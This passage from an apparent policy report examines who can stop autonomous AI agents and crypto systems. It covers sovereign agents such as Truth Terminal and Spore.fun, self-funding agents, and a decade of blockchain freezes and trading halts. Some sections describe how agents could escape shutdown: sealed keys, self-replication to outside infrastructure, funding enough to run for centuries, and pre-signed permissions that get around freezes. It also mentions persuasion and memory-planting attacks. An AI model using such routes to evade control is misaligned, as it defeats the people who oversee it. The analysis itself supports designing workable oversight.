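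ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, later reported that Ayrey had set up a foundation to manage the wallet and intellectual property. A foundation could limit his control, depending on who runs it. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* says that withdrawals needed the approval of both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council", but this account is secondhand and hard to reconcile with his statement that he managed the wallet. People did even routine jobs for the agent. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* found that the agent had not made the GOAT website credited to it.

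Truth Terminal therefore fails two of the tests of independence set out earlier, approval and custody. Ayrey also disclosed that he owned 1.25 million GOAT tokens, compared with the agent's 1.93 million, so he stood to gain from the posts of an agent he steered. He promised not to trade on what he knew. Such a conflict of interest is a good reason to place outside limits on an operator's control.

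### Spore.fun, Freysa and Automaton

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is a much stronger example of a system whose operators cannot stop its agents. Its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to raise money and create new agents. Hu and Rong place it near the hard end of their spectrum. The agents' keys sit in sealed processors on Phala, a network of rented machines, and the developers cannot read the keys or shut down an agent after launch. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes agents there with "no human able to reach in and stop them".

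These descriptions come from researchers and are not independent. Botao Amber Hu is an author of *Sovereign Agents*, of a later paper that makes similar claims and of the case study on which both draw, so their agreement adds little evidence. Even if an agent's developers cannot stop it, that does not mean that no human can. People who run the machines can switch them off, X can suspend an account, and buyers can stop buying an agent's tokens. Hu and Fangting (2026) report in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that market pressure has driven some Spore.fun agents to extinction.

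Freysa was a game in which people tried to talk an agent into handing over a prize pool. Hu and Rong say its decisions were binding and humans could override them only by persuading it. They call this sovereignty limited to one domain, because Freysa controlled only the prize. Their source is a blog post, and they do not say who hosted the agent or who could have replaced its model. An operator who can change the model before the next message arrives can strongly influence the result, even without control of the prize.

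The table lists all of these powers as unverified for Automaton, a 2026 project, meaning that each may or may not exist.

| Project | Who can pause it | Who can freeze its assets | Who can change its model | Who can cut its computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey; X can suspend its account | Ayrey at first, later reportedly a foundation | Ayrey, who trained it; current control unverified | Ayrey, by his account of early use; current host unverified |
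| Spore.fun | Not the developers, according to Hu and Rong; X can suspend accounts | Not the developers, who lack the keys; token issuers unverified | Unverified | Each host can stop its own machine; the effect on the agent is unverified |
| Freysa | Unverified | Nobody could overrule its prize decisions, according to Hu and Rong; otherwise unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Automaton | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

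Sealing an agent's keys determines who can sign for it, but reveals little about who controls its model or the computers it runs on. A depositor would need those details too before believing that nobody can interfere with the agent, and would need different evidence to believe that this is a good thing.

### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that depends on someone else's money stops when that person stops paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, needs no fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change.

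They describe four levels on the way there. At the first, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money, and can end it by revoking its credentials. At the second, the agent earns at least as much as it spends but still depends on one host or account, so shutting down that host or account stops it, however much money it has. At the third, it can start copies of itself faster than others remove them. At the fourth, it can also revise its own tools and strategies.

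Qu and colleagues think such agents are a near-term possibility but concede that fully self-sovereign ones do not yet exist. Their evidence on earnings shows why. One developer reported that an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars a week. These figures come from different systems, but an agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about 32 dollars a week left for all other expenses.

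The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects from start to finish. In 2025, a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard, though newer agents may do better. Qu and colleagues name other barriers: small errors accumulate over long jobs, an agent that rewrites its own instructions may lose abilities, and few benchmarks measure profit after costs.

Allen and colleagues use the term *unstoppable autonomous agents* for agents that nobody can shut down, whether someone deployed them to persist or they escaped from a controlled setting. An agent that can copy itself is also harder to stop. The survey cites experiments in which existing models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. The models could not yet complete the whole process of copying themselves onto outside infrastructure, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Providers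 that verify their customers are therefore already helping to prevent such copying, even if they introduced the checks to stop fraud.

These barriers protect people less from an agent that starts with a lot of money. At a dollar an hour, the treasury agent's 20 million dollars would pay for nearly 2,300 years of computing, so it would never have to find a customer. An operator who hands an agent a treasury and gives up the ability to shut it down has removed the economic barrier.

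Developers may be reluctant to go that far. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developers or pass surplus earnings to them, because developers want the income. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the money the agent needs to run, so an agent marketed as independent may still have an owner who can stop it.

### Who can still step in

Other companies may still be able to freeze an agent's assets after its operator has given up the power to stop it. Suppose the treasury agent holds 12 million dollars in a dollar-backed coin, 3 million at an exchange and 5 million in a token that no company issues. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar-backed coins, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. The coin's issuer and the exchange could together freeze 15 of the 20 million dollars without the company's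 help.

The remaining 5 million would still pay for the agent's computing for centuries, so such a freeze limits the damage without stopping the agent. A model provider can halt new decisions by refusing the agent's requests, but this leaves all the money where it is. The provider loses that power if the agent runs a copy of an openly available model, as Truth Terminal did, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

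| Outside party | What it can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse the agent's requests | Copies of open models |
| Host | Switch off its own machine | Machines that others own |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own coin | All other assets |
| Exchange | Block an account or a sale for ordinary money | Trades made elsewhere |
| Social platform | Suspend the agent's account | The agent's funds and code |
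| Validators acting together | Refuse the agent's transactions | Other blockchains |

Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the outside services an agent depends on. Websites would stop listing the agent, issuers would freeze its coins, and services that supply data to contracts would refuse to serve it, which they compare to quarantine. They also point out that an agent without money is bankrupt rather than dead, since anyone, even a stranger, can restart it by sending funds. Cutting off an agent's money is therefore closer to pausing it than to shutting it down.

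Qu and colleagues think centralized control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them, because agents can spread across providers and countries. That seems right. Making these agents rarer and poorer may be most of what anyone can achieve, but it still reduces the harm they can do.

Relying on outsiders is an odd way for depositors to gain independence. The four-of-seven clause suggested earlier for the lending market specified its key holders, trigger and time limit. A stablecoin issuer, by contrast, has no mandate from the depositors and need not share their view of what counts as an emergency. The company can also recover some of its old power by asking the issuer for a freeze. So removing the operator's switch may turn one power with written limits into several whose limits the depositors never agreed to.

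### Who answers for the losses

If the treasury agent loses 6 million dollars on a foolish investment, a depositor who wants compensation will have trouble finding anyone to sue. The company says it gave up control. The people who own the machines could not see what they were running, and the chip maker cannot access what runs inside its chips. Holders of the agent's token only invested in it. The agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot hold it liable.

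Hu and Rong call this diffused accountability. They argue that people at each layer have a reasonable excuse for what happens in the layers above, and that responsibility disappears along the chain. They conclude that traditional forms of accountability become "categorically inapplicable".

That goes too far, because the company alone decided to launch an agent with other people's money and no way of stopping it. A law could hold it liable for that decision regardless of who controlled the agent later. Hu and Fangting compare this to laws against abandoning animals, which hold owners responsible for letting the animal go. Such a law could not be enforced against a developer who launches an agent anonymously, and punishing a developer would not stop the agent. But it would give companies that want depositors to know their names a reason not to launch such agents.

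At present, companies may instead have an incentive to give up control of their agents. Allen and colleagues describe the prosecution of Roman Storm over Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of crypto payments. The legal argument in that case is more about whether someone was running a service than about who first wrote its code. A company may therefore hope to avoid liability by giving up control, which is one more reason to check its claim that it has done so.

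Qu and colleagues suggest letting courts impose duties on the agent itself, such as carrying insurance or posting a bond, while people who enable or profit from it remain liable. They warn that full legal personhood could shield those people from liability. They would also let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, but this is impossible if the agent's design puts its funds out of reach. A bond avoids the problem only if the company sets the money aside before launch, in an account that the agent does not control.

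A seemingly simpler rule would require every agent to have a human owner. Hu and Fangting test this idea with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, under which each agent must also have a designated heir. They play attackers against the standard and strengthen it after each attack, until an agent uses bought credentials and hired people to fabricate a human owner whose paperwork is in order but whom nobody can meet.

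### Protection from the operator, and from the agent

The case for removing an agent's off switch is that users should not have to trust whoever controls it. Allen and colleagues describe a trusted execution environment as a substitute for a promise to run certain code exactly as written. A conventional exchange promises not to look at customers' orders before placing its own, and customers rely on the courts to enforce that promise. If the exchange runs as a sealed program, customers can check for themselves that it does what was promised, at least if they trust the hardware.

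Attestation proves that a program ran unchanged, but if the company keeps its code secret, depositors still cannot check whether the program is fair. Even when the code is public, depositors have little idea how a language model it calls will judge an unfamiliar investment. Sealing the agent protects them well from an operator who would swap the program or steal the keys, but does little for them if the program was poor when it launched.

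Outsiders can also influence an agent that its operator cannot correct. Hu and Rong mention attacks that plant false memories or instructions, and the aim of Freysa's game was to persuade the agent. If someone talks the treasury agent into a ruinous loan, the seal prevents an engineer from stopping it.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents should trade through smart contracts because nobody can sue an agent, and termination is the only real consequence it can face for breaking an agreement. An agent that nobody can terminate doesn't face even that consequence. The argument therefore supports unstoppable contracts, which hold a payment until the work is done, much more strongly than it supports unstoppable agents.

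Whether to give up an emergency switch depends on what the switch can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure of the treasury agent would cost an extra 4.8 million dollars if nobody could step in. An operator who can replace the code could steal 20 million, so giving up that power reduces expected losses if theft by the operator is more than about a quarter as likely as such a failure. An operator who can only pause the market might cause 100,000 dollars of needless disruption, so giving up the pause reduces expected losses only if abuse is more than 48 times as likely as a failure. This comparison assumes that a pause would prevent the same loss as a change of code, and the case for keeping the pause would be weaker if the operator could renew it forever. Still, fear of a dishonest operator is a much better reason to give up the power to replace the code than to give up a short,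 limited pause.

### Stops that no operator holds

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls for a last-resort way to interrupt agents because blockchain transactions are irreversible, so even a rare mistake can be catastrophic. It proposes monitors that detect unusual behavior and then revoke the agent's permissions, pause it or close its positions safely.

Hu and Rong's remedies are mostly directions for research. They ask whether designers could build infrastructure that resists arbitrary interference but permits a narrow, legitimate intervention. They also suggest writing limits into an agent before launch, using its need for money and computing as leverage, and letting validators or communities act together where no single party can. Because an agent may have no home country, they favor international cooperation. They offer no test for any of these proposals, and it would be difficult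 to carry out the first without appointing somebody to decide which interventions are legitimate.

Limits built in before launch look the most practical. Allen and colleagues recommend caps on how much an agent may spend and how often it may transact, along with automatic circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when it behaves abnormally. For example, the treasury's contract might block all payments if more than a million dollars left within an hour. No operator would control the block, so none could abuse it, and it would work at any hour.

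Somebody would still have to decide when payments resume. If the contract lifted the block automatically after 72 hours, a hijacked agent could wait and then continue. If a person had to lift it, that person could refuse, which would give them nearly the same power to pause the agent that the company had given up. Depositors could reduce the problem by lifting only part of the block, as suggested earlier for an expired pause, and letting several independent key holders decide when new investments resume. But the company could then no longer truthfully advertise an agent that nobody can stop, because a small group of people would control when it could invest again.

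## Freezes and pauses on blockchains, 2016 to 2026

Since at least 2016, small groups such as validators, councils and companies have halted blockchain markets, frozen other people's accounts and sometimes emptied them, mostly on systems whose promoters said nobody was in charge. These cases are the largest body of evidence on emergency powers over supposedly uncontrolled systems. Few of the systems were AI agents, so the cases offer little guidance on how an agent would respond to a freeze. But they show how people use such powers, and the treasury agent's funds would be held in the same kind of contracts.

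### A decade of thefts

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, with losses totaling $78.81 billion, and sorted them by whether an emergency power could have helped.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Losses in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapses, such as the Terra coin and the FTX exchange | 10 | 61.80 |
| Other losses that no override could have stopped, such as frauds by developers | 94 | 7.41 |
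| Technical exploits open to intervention | 601 | 9.60 |

Ten collapses account for 78 percent of the money lost, and a pause would not have saved it. A treasury agent that ruined itself through bad lending would probably be a similar case. The data are therefore much more useful for evaluating a power to stop thieves than a power to correct an agent's poor judgment.

Somebody intervened in 130 of the 601 exploits, slightly more than a fifth, but those 130 accounted for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion involved. People evidently intervene in large thefts but not in most small ones. The count is slightly imprecise because it includes some precautionary measures. A forum post on the same dataset, *Legitimate Overrides*, gives 137 interventions.

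According to the post, people tried to save 80.6 percent of the money at risk and recovered 26.5 percent. The post gives the difference as 7.7 billion dollars, which looks like a mistake, since that is roughly the whole amount people tried to save. The difference is closer to 5.2 billion.

### Why the success rates do not rank the holders

For 52 of the interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify who acted, how fast and with what result.

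| Holder | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| General vote | 5 | Days or weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The 87.8 percent for votes is the average of five scores, not the share of votes that succeeded, so this table doesn't establish that votes work best and key holders worst. The scores are 100 each for Ethereum, Gnosis and MakerDAO, 73 for Sui and 66 for VeChain. Sui's score matches the share of the stolen money that its validators froze, 162 million dollars out of about 220 million. The councils' rate must be an average too, because no whole number of successes out of nine gives 54.4 percent.

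Voters in the five cases also had an easier task. On Sui and Gnosis, someone had already frozen the money before the vote, so voters only had to decide what to do with it. MakerDAO's voters were responding to a fall in price, not a theft. They changed the terms on which MakerDAO exchanged the dollar-backed coin USDC, which had briefly dropped below one dollar. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that their vote cases are mostly recoveries and hybrids.

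Votes that failed to contain a theft hardly appear in the data, partly because a community has no reason to vote once it sees that it is too late. Euler, a lending protocol without a quick override, lost 197 million dollars in March 2023 and got money back by negotiating with the thief. Elem and Talmon leave Euler out, which is defensible because no vote contained the theft. If they had counted it as a vote that saved nothing, the average for votes would have dropped from 87.8 to 73.2 percent. They also moved two other cases out of the vote group while revising the paper, and with so few cases, any such decision affects the average.

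Key holders respond fastest but save the least on average, although Elem and Talmon argue that faster intervention saves more. Both can be true if key holders handle the fastest thefts, in which most of the money is gone before anyone can respond. A fair comparison would require similar thefts handled by different holders more or less by chance, and the 52 cases include very few of those.

Elem and Talmon also measure these times from the first credible alert, which leaves out any delay in detecting the attack. Nobody noticed the theft of 625 million dollars from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 for six days. Even when a council acts promptly, the losses can be large. When thieves used a developer's compromised wallet to attack Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council stopped them on every affected network within two hours of the first theft, but they still took 50 million dollars.

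Interventions on single accounts or functions saved an average of 43.5 percent of the money, against 40.4 percent for those on whole applications or networks, and were slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes against 114. The median shares saved were much lower, at 25.8 percent for the narrow interventions and 10.0 percent for the broad ones, because a few nearly complete rescues pull up both averages. These results don't support the idea that a power must be broad to be effective, though they don't prove that narrower powers work better, since their holders may have faced easier thefts.

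### A power law that fails its test

Elem and Talmon also report that losses follow a *power law* with an exponent of about 1.33, meaning that the chance of a loss exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles. On the usual reading of the exponent, that factor is about 2.5, so losses above 20 million dollars would be about 40% as common as losses above 10 million.

They support this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the distribution a model predicts and the one in the data. The gap is 0.150, meaning that at some loss size, the model's prediction for the share of losses below that size is off by 15 percentage points. They take the p-value of under 0.001 as confirmation, but in a goodness-of-fit test a small p-value is evidence against the model. If losses really followed this power law, fewer than one sample in a thousand would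 show a gap this large. A small p-value would support their case only if it came from a different kind of test, such as a comparison with a rival distribution, and they do not report one.

The concentration of losses is another reason to doubt the fit. Fewer than 50 exploits account for about 80 percent of the losses in the group of 601, but a power law with this exponent, applied to the whole group, would put only about 54 percent in the top 50.

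The concentration is a simple count, so it holds despite the failed test. It also matters more to a designer, because most of the value of an emergency power comes from a handful of enormous thefts. But it makes yearly trends hard to trust. For example, one or two large recoveries could produce much of the rise in the success rate of interventions from 10.9 percent in 2024 to 82.5 percent in 2025. *Legitimate Overrides* reports this rise and takes it as evidence that the industry is becoming professional.

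Averages can't show whether holders kept to the purpose of their power. For that one has to look at particular cases.

### The fork of 2016 and the issuers' freezes

The first famous override, also among the most drastic, followed an attack on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on an Ethereum smart contract. In June 2016, an attacker drained roughly 50 million dollars in ether from the fund. The contract's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks. In that time, most of the community agreed to adopt new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it.

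Some users refused the change and kept running the unaltered ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the split now held coins on both ledgers. People who thought the override was illegitimate could therefore keep the system they had signed up for, which is a better way out than most emergency powers leave their opponents.

Leaving by splitting the ledger would do little for depositors in the treasury agent's market if that market held dollar-backed coins. The split would produce two copies of each coin, but the issuer would redeem only one, so it would in effect choose which ledger survived.

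Issuers also use their own power to freeze coins far more casually. Circle's terms for USDC allow it to freeze coins held at "Blocked Addresses". In January 2026 Tether blocked wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, that held 182 million dollars. Elem and Talmon call this Tether's largest freeze ever. They also list a case in which the issuer of another token, WLFI, used a blacklist that affected 107 million dollars belonging to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun.

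Issuers use these freezes for more than thefts, and they don't need a vote to impose them. Circle's terms define the purpose of its freezes so broadly that it is hard to accuse the company of exceeding it, and a power that broad from the start has little room to grow.

Blockchain networks disclose their freezing powers less openly. A survey of 166 blockchains, cited by Elem and Talmon, found that 16 had active freezing functions and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes.

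### Sui: two transactions and no more

The response to the May 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, shows how tightly a community can define a reassignment. After validators froze the two accounts that held 162 million dollars of the stolen money, Cetus asked for a vote on taking it back without the thief's signature.

The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, published the rules for the vote in advance. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake. Validators holding more than half of the stake had to vote for or against, and the votes in favor had to outweigh those against. The foundation excluded its own stake. People who had entrusted stake to a validator could move it to another if they disagreed with its vote.

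These rules would have let validators with just over a quarter of the stake approve the plan, but validators with 90.9 percent voted for it. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that voting, which could last seven days, ended after two because the remaining votes could no longer change the result.

The best feature of the plan was its narrow scope. The upgrade let a designated address act for the thief's two accounts in two specified transactions, one for each account. The code recognized only those two transactions, so any further seizure, including one from a third account, would have required another upgrade.

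The process was weaker before and after the vote. Nobody had voted on the freeze itself, and the rules set no date for lifting it. If the proposal had failed, there would have been no upgrade, yet the thief's accounts might have stayed frozen indefinitely. That hardly matters for an obvious thief, but it would matter a great deal to a depositor whose accounts validators had frozen by mistake.

The recovered money went to an account with six keys, any four of which could move it. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec held two each. OtterSec was supposed to check every payment against the published plan, and the foundation promised to sign only if other signers could not. But Cetus and the foundation together had four keys, so they could have moved the money without OtterSec. The foundation was also lending Cetus money for the recovery. There is no sign that either misused the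 arrangement. Requiring at least one signature from each organization would have made the audit compulsory, but the money would then have been locked up if OtterSec had lost both its keys.

### StakeWise: giving up most of it

StakeWise issues tokens that represent deposits staked on two networks. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes how the project's seven-member emergency group recovered the StakeWise tokens stolen from Balancer in November 2025.

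The tokens' contracts let accounts called *controllers* create tokens or destroy them in anyone's wallet. The group made the StakeWise DAO's wallet a controller. It destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet, created the same number in its own, and then removed the wallet's controller rights. StakeWise said it would return the money to the victims in proportion to their balances before the theft.

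The group therefore used its power for a sensible purpose, though no written rule limited the controllers to that purpose. StakeWise itself called the route a loophole. Until then, depositors could easily have overlooked that seven people had the power to destroy their tokens. The core team held only one of the seven signatures, which reduced the risk but not the group's power.

StakeWise then proposed that the first use of the power be "the last such time". StakeWise's *[SWIP-37] Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* explains that an attacker who deceived or compromised the emergency group could take tokens from ordinary users. Under the proposal, the DAO would give up ownership of both token contracts and could never appoint another controller.

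StakeWise proposed less than the slogan implied. It suggested keeping control of the smaller token, osGNO, until it had launched a planned product that needed a controller. It also wanted to keep the emergency group, but only to block malicious decisions by the DAO. This was still a real reduction, because blocking decisions is a much smaller power than destroying and creating tokens.

DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto projects, lists the vote as closing on 12 December 2025 with 5.76 million votes, all in favor. That is about a quarter of the largest turnout it records for StakeWise, 21.97 million. This suggests that few people objected, but also that few paid attention.

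StakeWise's product plan shows how promises to give up an emergency power tend to get delayed. The operator usually has an ordinary business reason to keep the same access a little longer, so it seldom has to say that it wants to keep the power.

### Balancer: the pause that had expired

By the time of the theft on 3 November 2025, Balancer had given up its power to pause its older pools. The attacker exploited a rounding error. According to the developers' account, as reported by ForkLog, some trades rounded amounts down, and the attacker accumulated these tiny discrepancies until the pools' recorded balances were badly wrong.

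According to Rekt's *Balancer*, an account of the theft, controls run by the security firm Hypernative triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later they had frozen every newer (v6) pool that Balancer could still pause. The same warning did not help the older v5 pools. Tracking firms estimated the total theft at about $128 million.

This is close to a natural experiment, since two versions of a product had a similar flaw and only one could still be paused. The versions also differed in other ways, and the attacker chose which pools to hit first, so the comparison is imperfect. But nobody disputes that the v5 pools stayed open because they could no longer be paused. Several audits had missed the error, so years of apparently safe operation were weaker evidence of safety than Balancer had thought.

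The pause right was also used only for its intended purpose. It applied to particular pools, and a monitoring system supplied the evidence. The time limit was written in code and held as its designers intended, even on the day when Balancer would most have wanted to break it, but this was expensive.

The networks' responses to the attack complicate the case for letting a power expire. According to Rekt, Polygon's validators refused the attacker's transactions, and Gnosis restricted transfers off its network. Berachain, whose exchange ran on Balancer's code, resorted to an emergency fork. Sonic froze the attacker's accounts. A month later, Gnosis also adopted a fork, to recover a reported 9.4 million dollars. Balancer's narrow right to pause the pools had expired, but depositors were still subject to the networks' broader powers, which had not expired with it.

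The Sonic freeze also shows that a power can be too narrow. Elem and Talmon report that it was in place within two hours, but that 78.5 percent of the funds were lost anyway. The freeze blocked transfers from the named accounts, but the attacker signed a permission for another account to take the money, which the freeze did not cover. An AI agent that expected a freeze could sign such permissions beforehand. A block on one account has to cover everything the account has authorized, or an attacker can use these permissions to get around it.

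Operators have options between a permanent pause right and one that ends for good. Lido, another staking service, describes one such option in *Emergency Brakes*. The pause right works once and expires on a set date, so its holders need a new grant to pause again.

### Arbitrum: an unlimited power with a careful record

The 2026 cases mainly involve the elected council of the Arbitrum rollup. In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO through a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. About $71 million of it, held as 30,766 ether, was in an account on Arbitrum.

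The council had no function for freezing an account, so it moved the ether instead. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it first changed the contract on Ethereum that passes instructions to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender. It then used the function to send the ether from the thief's account to a holding address, and restored the original contract. All of this happened in a single transaction, so nobody else could use the function before it was removed. Only a decision by Arbitrum's voters could release the ether.

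The freeze must have happened on 20 April, a day or two after the theft. The notice dates it to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already appeared just after midnight that morning.

The council moved the funds without the holder's signature. People called this a freeze, and in effect it was one, because the council did not decide who would get the money. But the contract did not limit where the council could send the funds, so the restraint came from its members. In a reply on the foundation's forum, Robby Greenfield supported the decision but asked what would stop the council from adding the function again for some other purpose. Other replies asked who could request an action, and on what evidence.

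Smart contracts can rule out some uses of emergency powers. Elem and Talmon describe the emergency group at Curve, a trading protocol. The group can stop new token rewards and pause a reserve that steadies the price of Curve's coin, but it cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. Elem and Talmon also recommend publishing the criteria for an intervention before any incident. Arbitrum's council can replace core contracts immediately, so published criteria would restrain it only as far as its members chose to follow them.

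The freeze then drew a legal claim that the council had presumably not had in mind. Unchained reports that on 1 May a federal court in New York barred the DAO from moving the ether. Families with more than 877 million dollars in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea claimed it as North Korean property because North Korea was thought to be behind the theft. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's voters approved giving the money to a fund for Kelp's victims, with 90.96 percent in favor, but the court order blocked the transfer. The Defiant reported that the court later allowed a transfer to the company Aave LLC, which promised to comply with whatever the court required.

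Creditors could not reach the ether while the thief held it, but once a known group could move it, a court could give that group orders. The treasury agent's operator should expect court orders too if it freezes money. It takes on legal duties to people who have never used its market, and a freeze planned for three days may last until a judge ends it.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) reports that the council acted again, repairing a contract that carries out voters' decisions. The repair came about 66 hours after the foundation alerted the council, and the report says no funds were ever at risk. The council had a fair reason to skip an ordinary vote, which would have made the flaw public before anyone fixed it, even though the repair sounds more like maintenance than an emergency. But a council can use this argument for almost any bug. It would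 help to have a rule that separates secret repairs from other emergencies and requires an outside review after each secret repair.

The council used the impersonation technique again in October, after thieves stole funds from the crypto exchange Binance on the 29th. The next day it took 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, from an account linked to the theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written report with a human editor. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, puts the value at $30 million and notes new questions about who controls upgrades. Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The order has a wider reach than the council's action, but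 it works only where someone obeys it.

Arbitrum's token holders vote with ARB. A proposal to give Binance the frozen assets reached its quorum of 150 million ARB in December 2026, with 160.6 million in favor, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The frozen assets included 74.6 million ARB, about half of that quorum, so by moving them the council also took a large block of potential votes away from the thief. Few people would object to that in this case, but a council that can move voting tokens can change the electorate that is supposed to restrain it.

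The purpose of the power has not changed, since both seizures responded to an obvious theft and left the final decision to voters. But the technique now looks more ordinary. The council had to invent it in April, and in October it was available within a day. Three emergency actions in about six months are too few to establish a trend, but the next request will be harder to refuse than the first was.

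### Hyperliquid: when the holder has money at stake

The worst case on this record, at the exchange Hyperliquid, involved no stolen funds. Hyperliquid runs its own blockchain, where traders bet on token prices through contracts called perpetual futures. A *long* position gains when the price rises, and a *short* position gains when it falls. When a trader cannot cover a loss, a vault of other users' deposits may take over the position.

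In March 2025 the vault was left holding a huge short position in a minor token, JELLY, while the token's price rose. Validators voted to delist the market, closed everyone's positions and set the settlement price at 0.0095 dollars. FXStreet (2025) reports that one of the large trader's accounts had opened its short at that price, and that the vault made a profit of 703,000 dollars.

The choice of price made a difference of about 11 million dollars to the vault. The closing price, which the Hyper Foundation, the exchange's backer, later used for refunds, was 0.037555 dollars. That was 0.028055 dollars above the chosen price, on 392 million tokens. At the closing price the vault would have lost some 10.3 million dollars, which fits The Defiant's report that it was briefly down 10 million.

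Hyperliquid cited evidence of suspicious market activity, which was a reasonable concern. If somebody had pushed the price up to drain the vault, settling at that price would have rewarded the manipulation. But delisting the market was enough to stop the loss from growing. By also setting a price that gave the vault a profit, Hyperliquid went beyond a halt and took money from traders on the other side, including those who had done nothing wrong.

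Hyperliquid's validators were ruling on a market in which the exchange's own vault was the biggest loser. Blockworks reported that five validators belonging to Hyperliquid's foundation held more than half of the stake, and described the decision as a discretionary call to save the protocol's own capital. Sui's foundation had left its stake out of the vote on Cetus.

After an outcry, the foundation refunded traders with long positions as if they had settled at the closing price, except for addresses it had flagged. That repaired most of the damage to honest users, but the foundation still decided which users counted as honest. Hyperliquid also moved delisting votes onto the ledger so that anyone could check them, AMBCrypto reported. This is an improvement, but it doesn't add an independent party if the same five validators can still outweigh the rest.

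The company behind the treasury agent could easily end up in this position, because it can pause the market in which the agent invests the treasury. Its key holders would be tempted to pause trading on days when the treasury was losing money. The simplest protection is to let them pause trading but never set a price, and to have the contract settle any closed positions by a formula that everyone could read before they traded.

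## Trading halts and cancelled trades in regulated markets

Regulated exchanges also have to decide who may halt trading and who may cancel trades. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a percentage fixed in advance, so nobody has to judge whether there is an emergency. The London Metal Exchange (LME) relied on its managers' judgment in March 2022, when it suspended its nickel market and cancelled a morning's trades.

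### Halts at a fixed fall

A *circuit breaker* halts trading when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges adopted a market-wide one in 1988, after a crash in which the Dow Jones index lost more than 20 percent in a day. The current version uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m.

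The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the time of each halt and how far the market had fallen.

| Date | Time of the 7 percent halt | Fall by the day's close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
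| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The breaker is meant to slow a fall, not prevent one, so these closes don't in themselves mean it failed. The Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. But the group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from six trading and investment firms, so the people who run the breaker were largely assessing their own work. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the trigger. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

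The exchanges take restarting seriously, whereas Perez found that it almost never gets serious attention in rules for stopping AI. They rehearse halts several times a year. While preparing a 2019 test of how to reopen after a 20 percent fall, they discovered that their plans for the next morning differed, and they agreed on a common procedure. An operator that has never practised reopening its market may well discover similar problems only when it has to reopen.

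Choosing the threshold took longer. The original triggers were set in Dow points. Before 2020, they halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997, when a fall of 350 points, or 4.54 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. After the market reopened at 3:06 p.m., prices fell quickly and reached the next trigger, 550 points, by 3:30, so the exchanges closed early. Regulators then switched to percentages and required much larger falls to trigger a halt.

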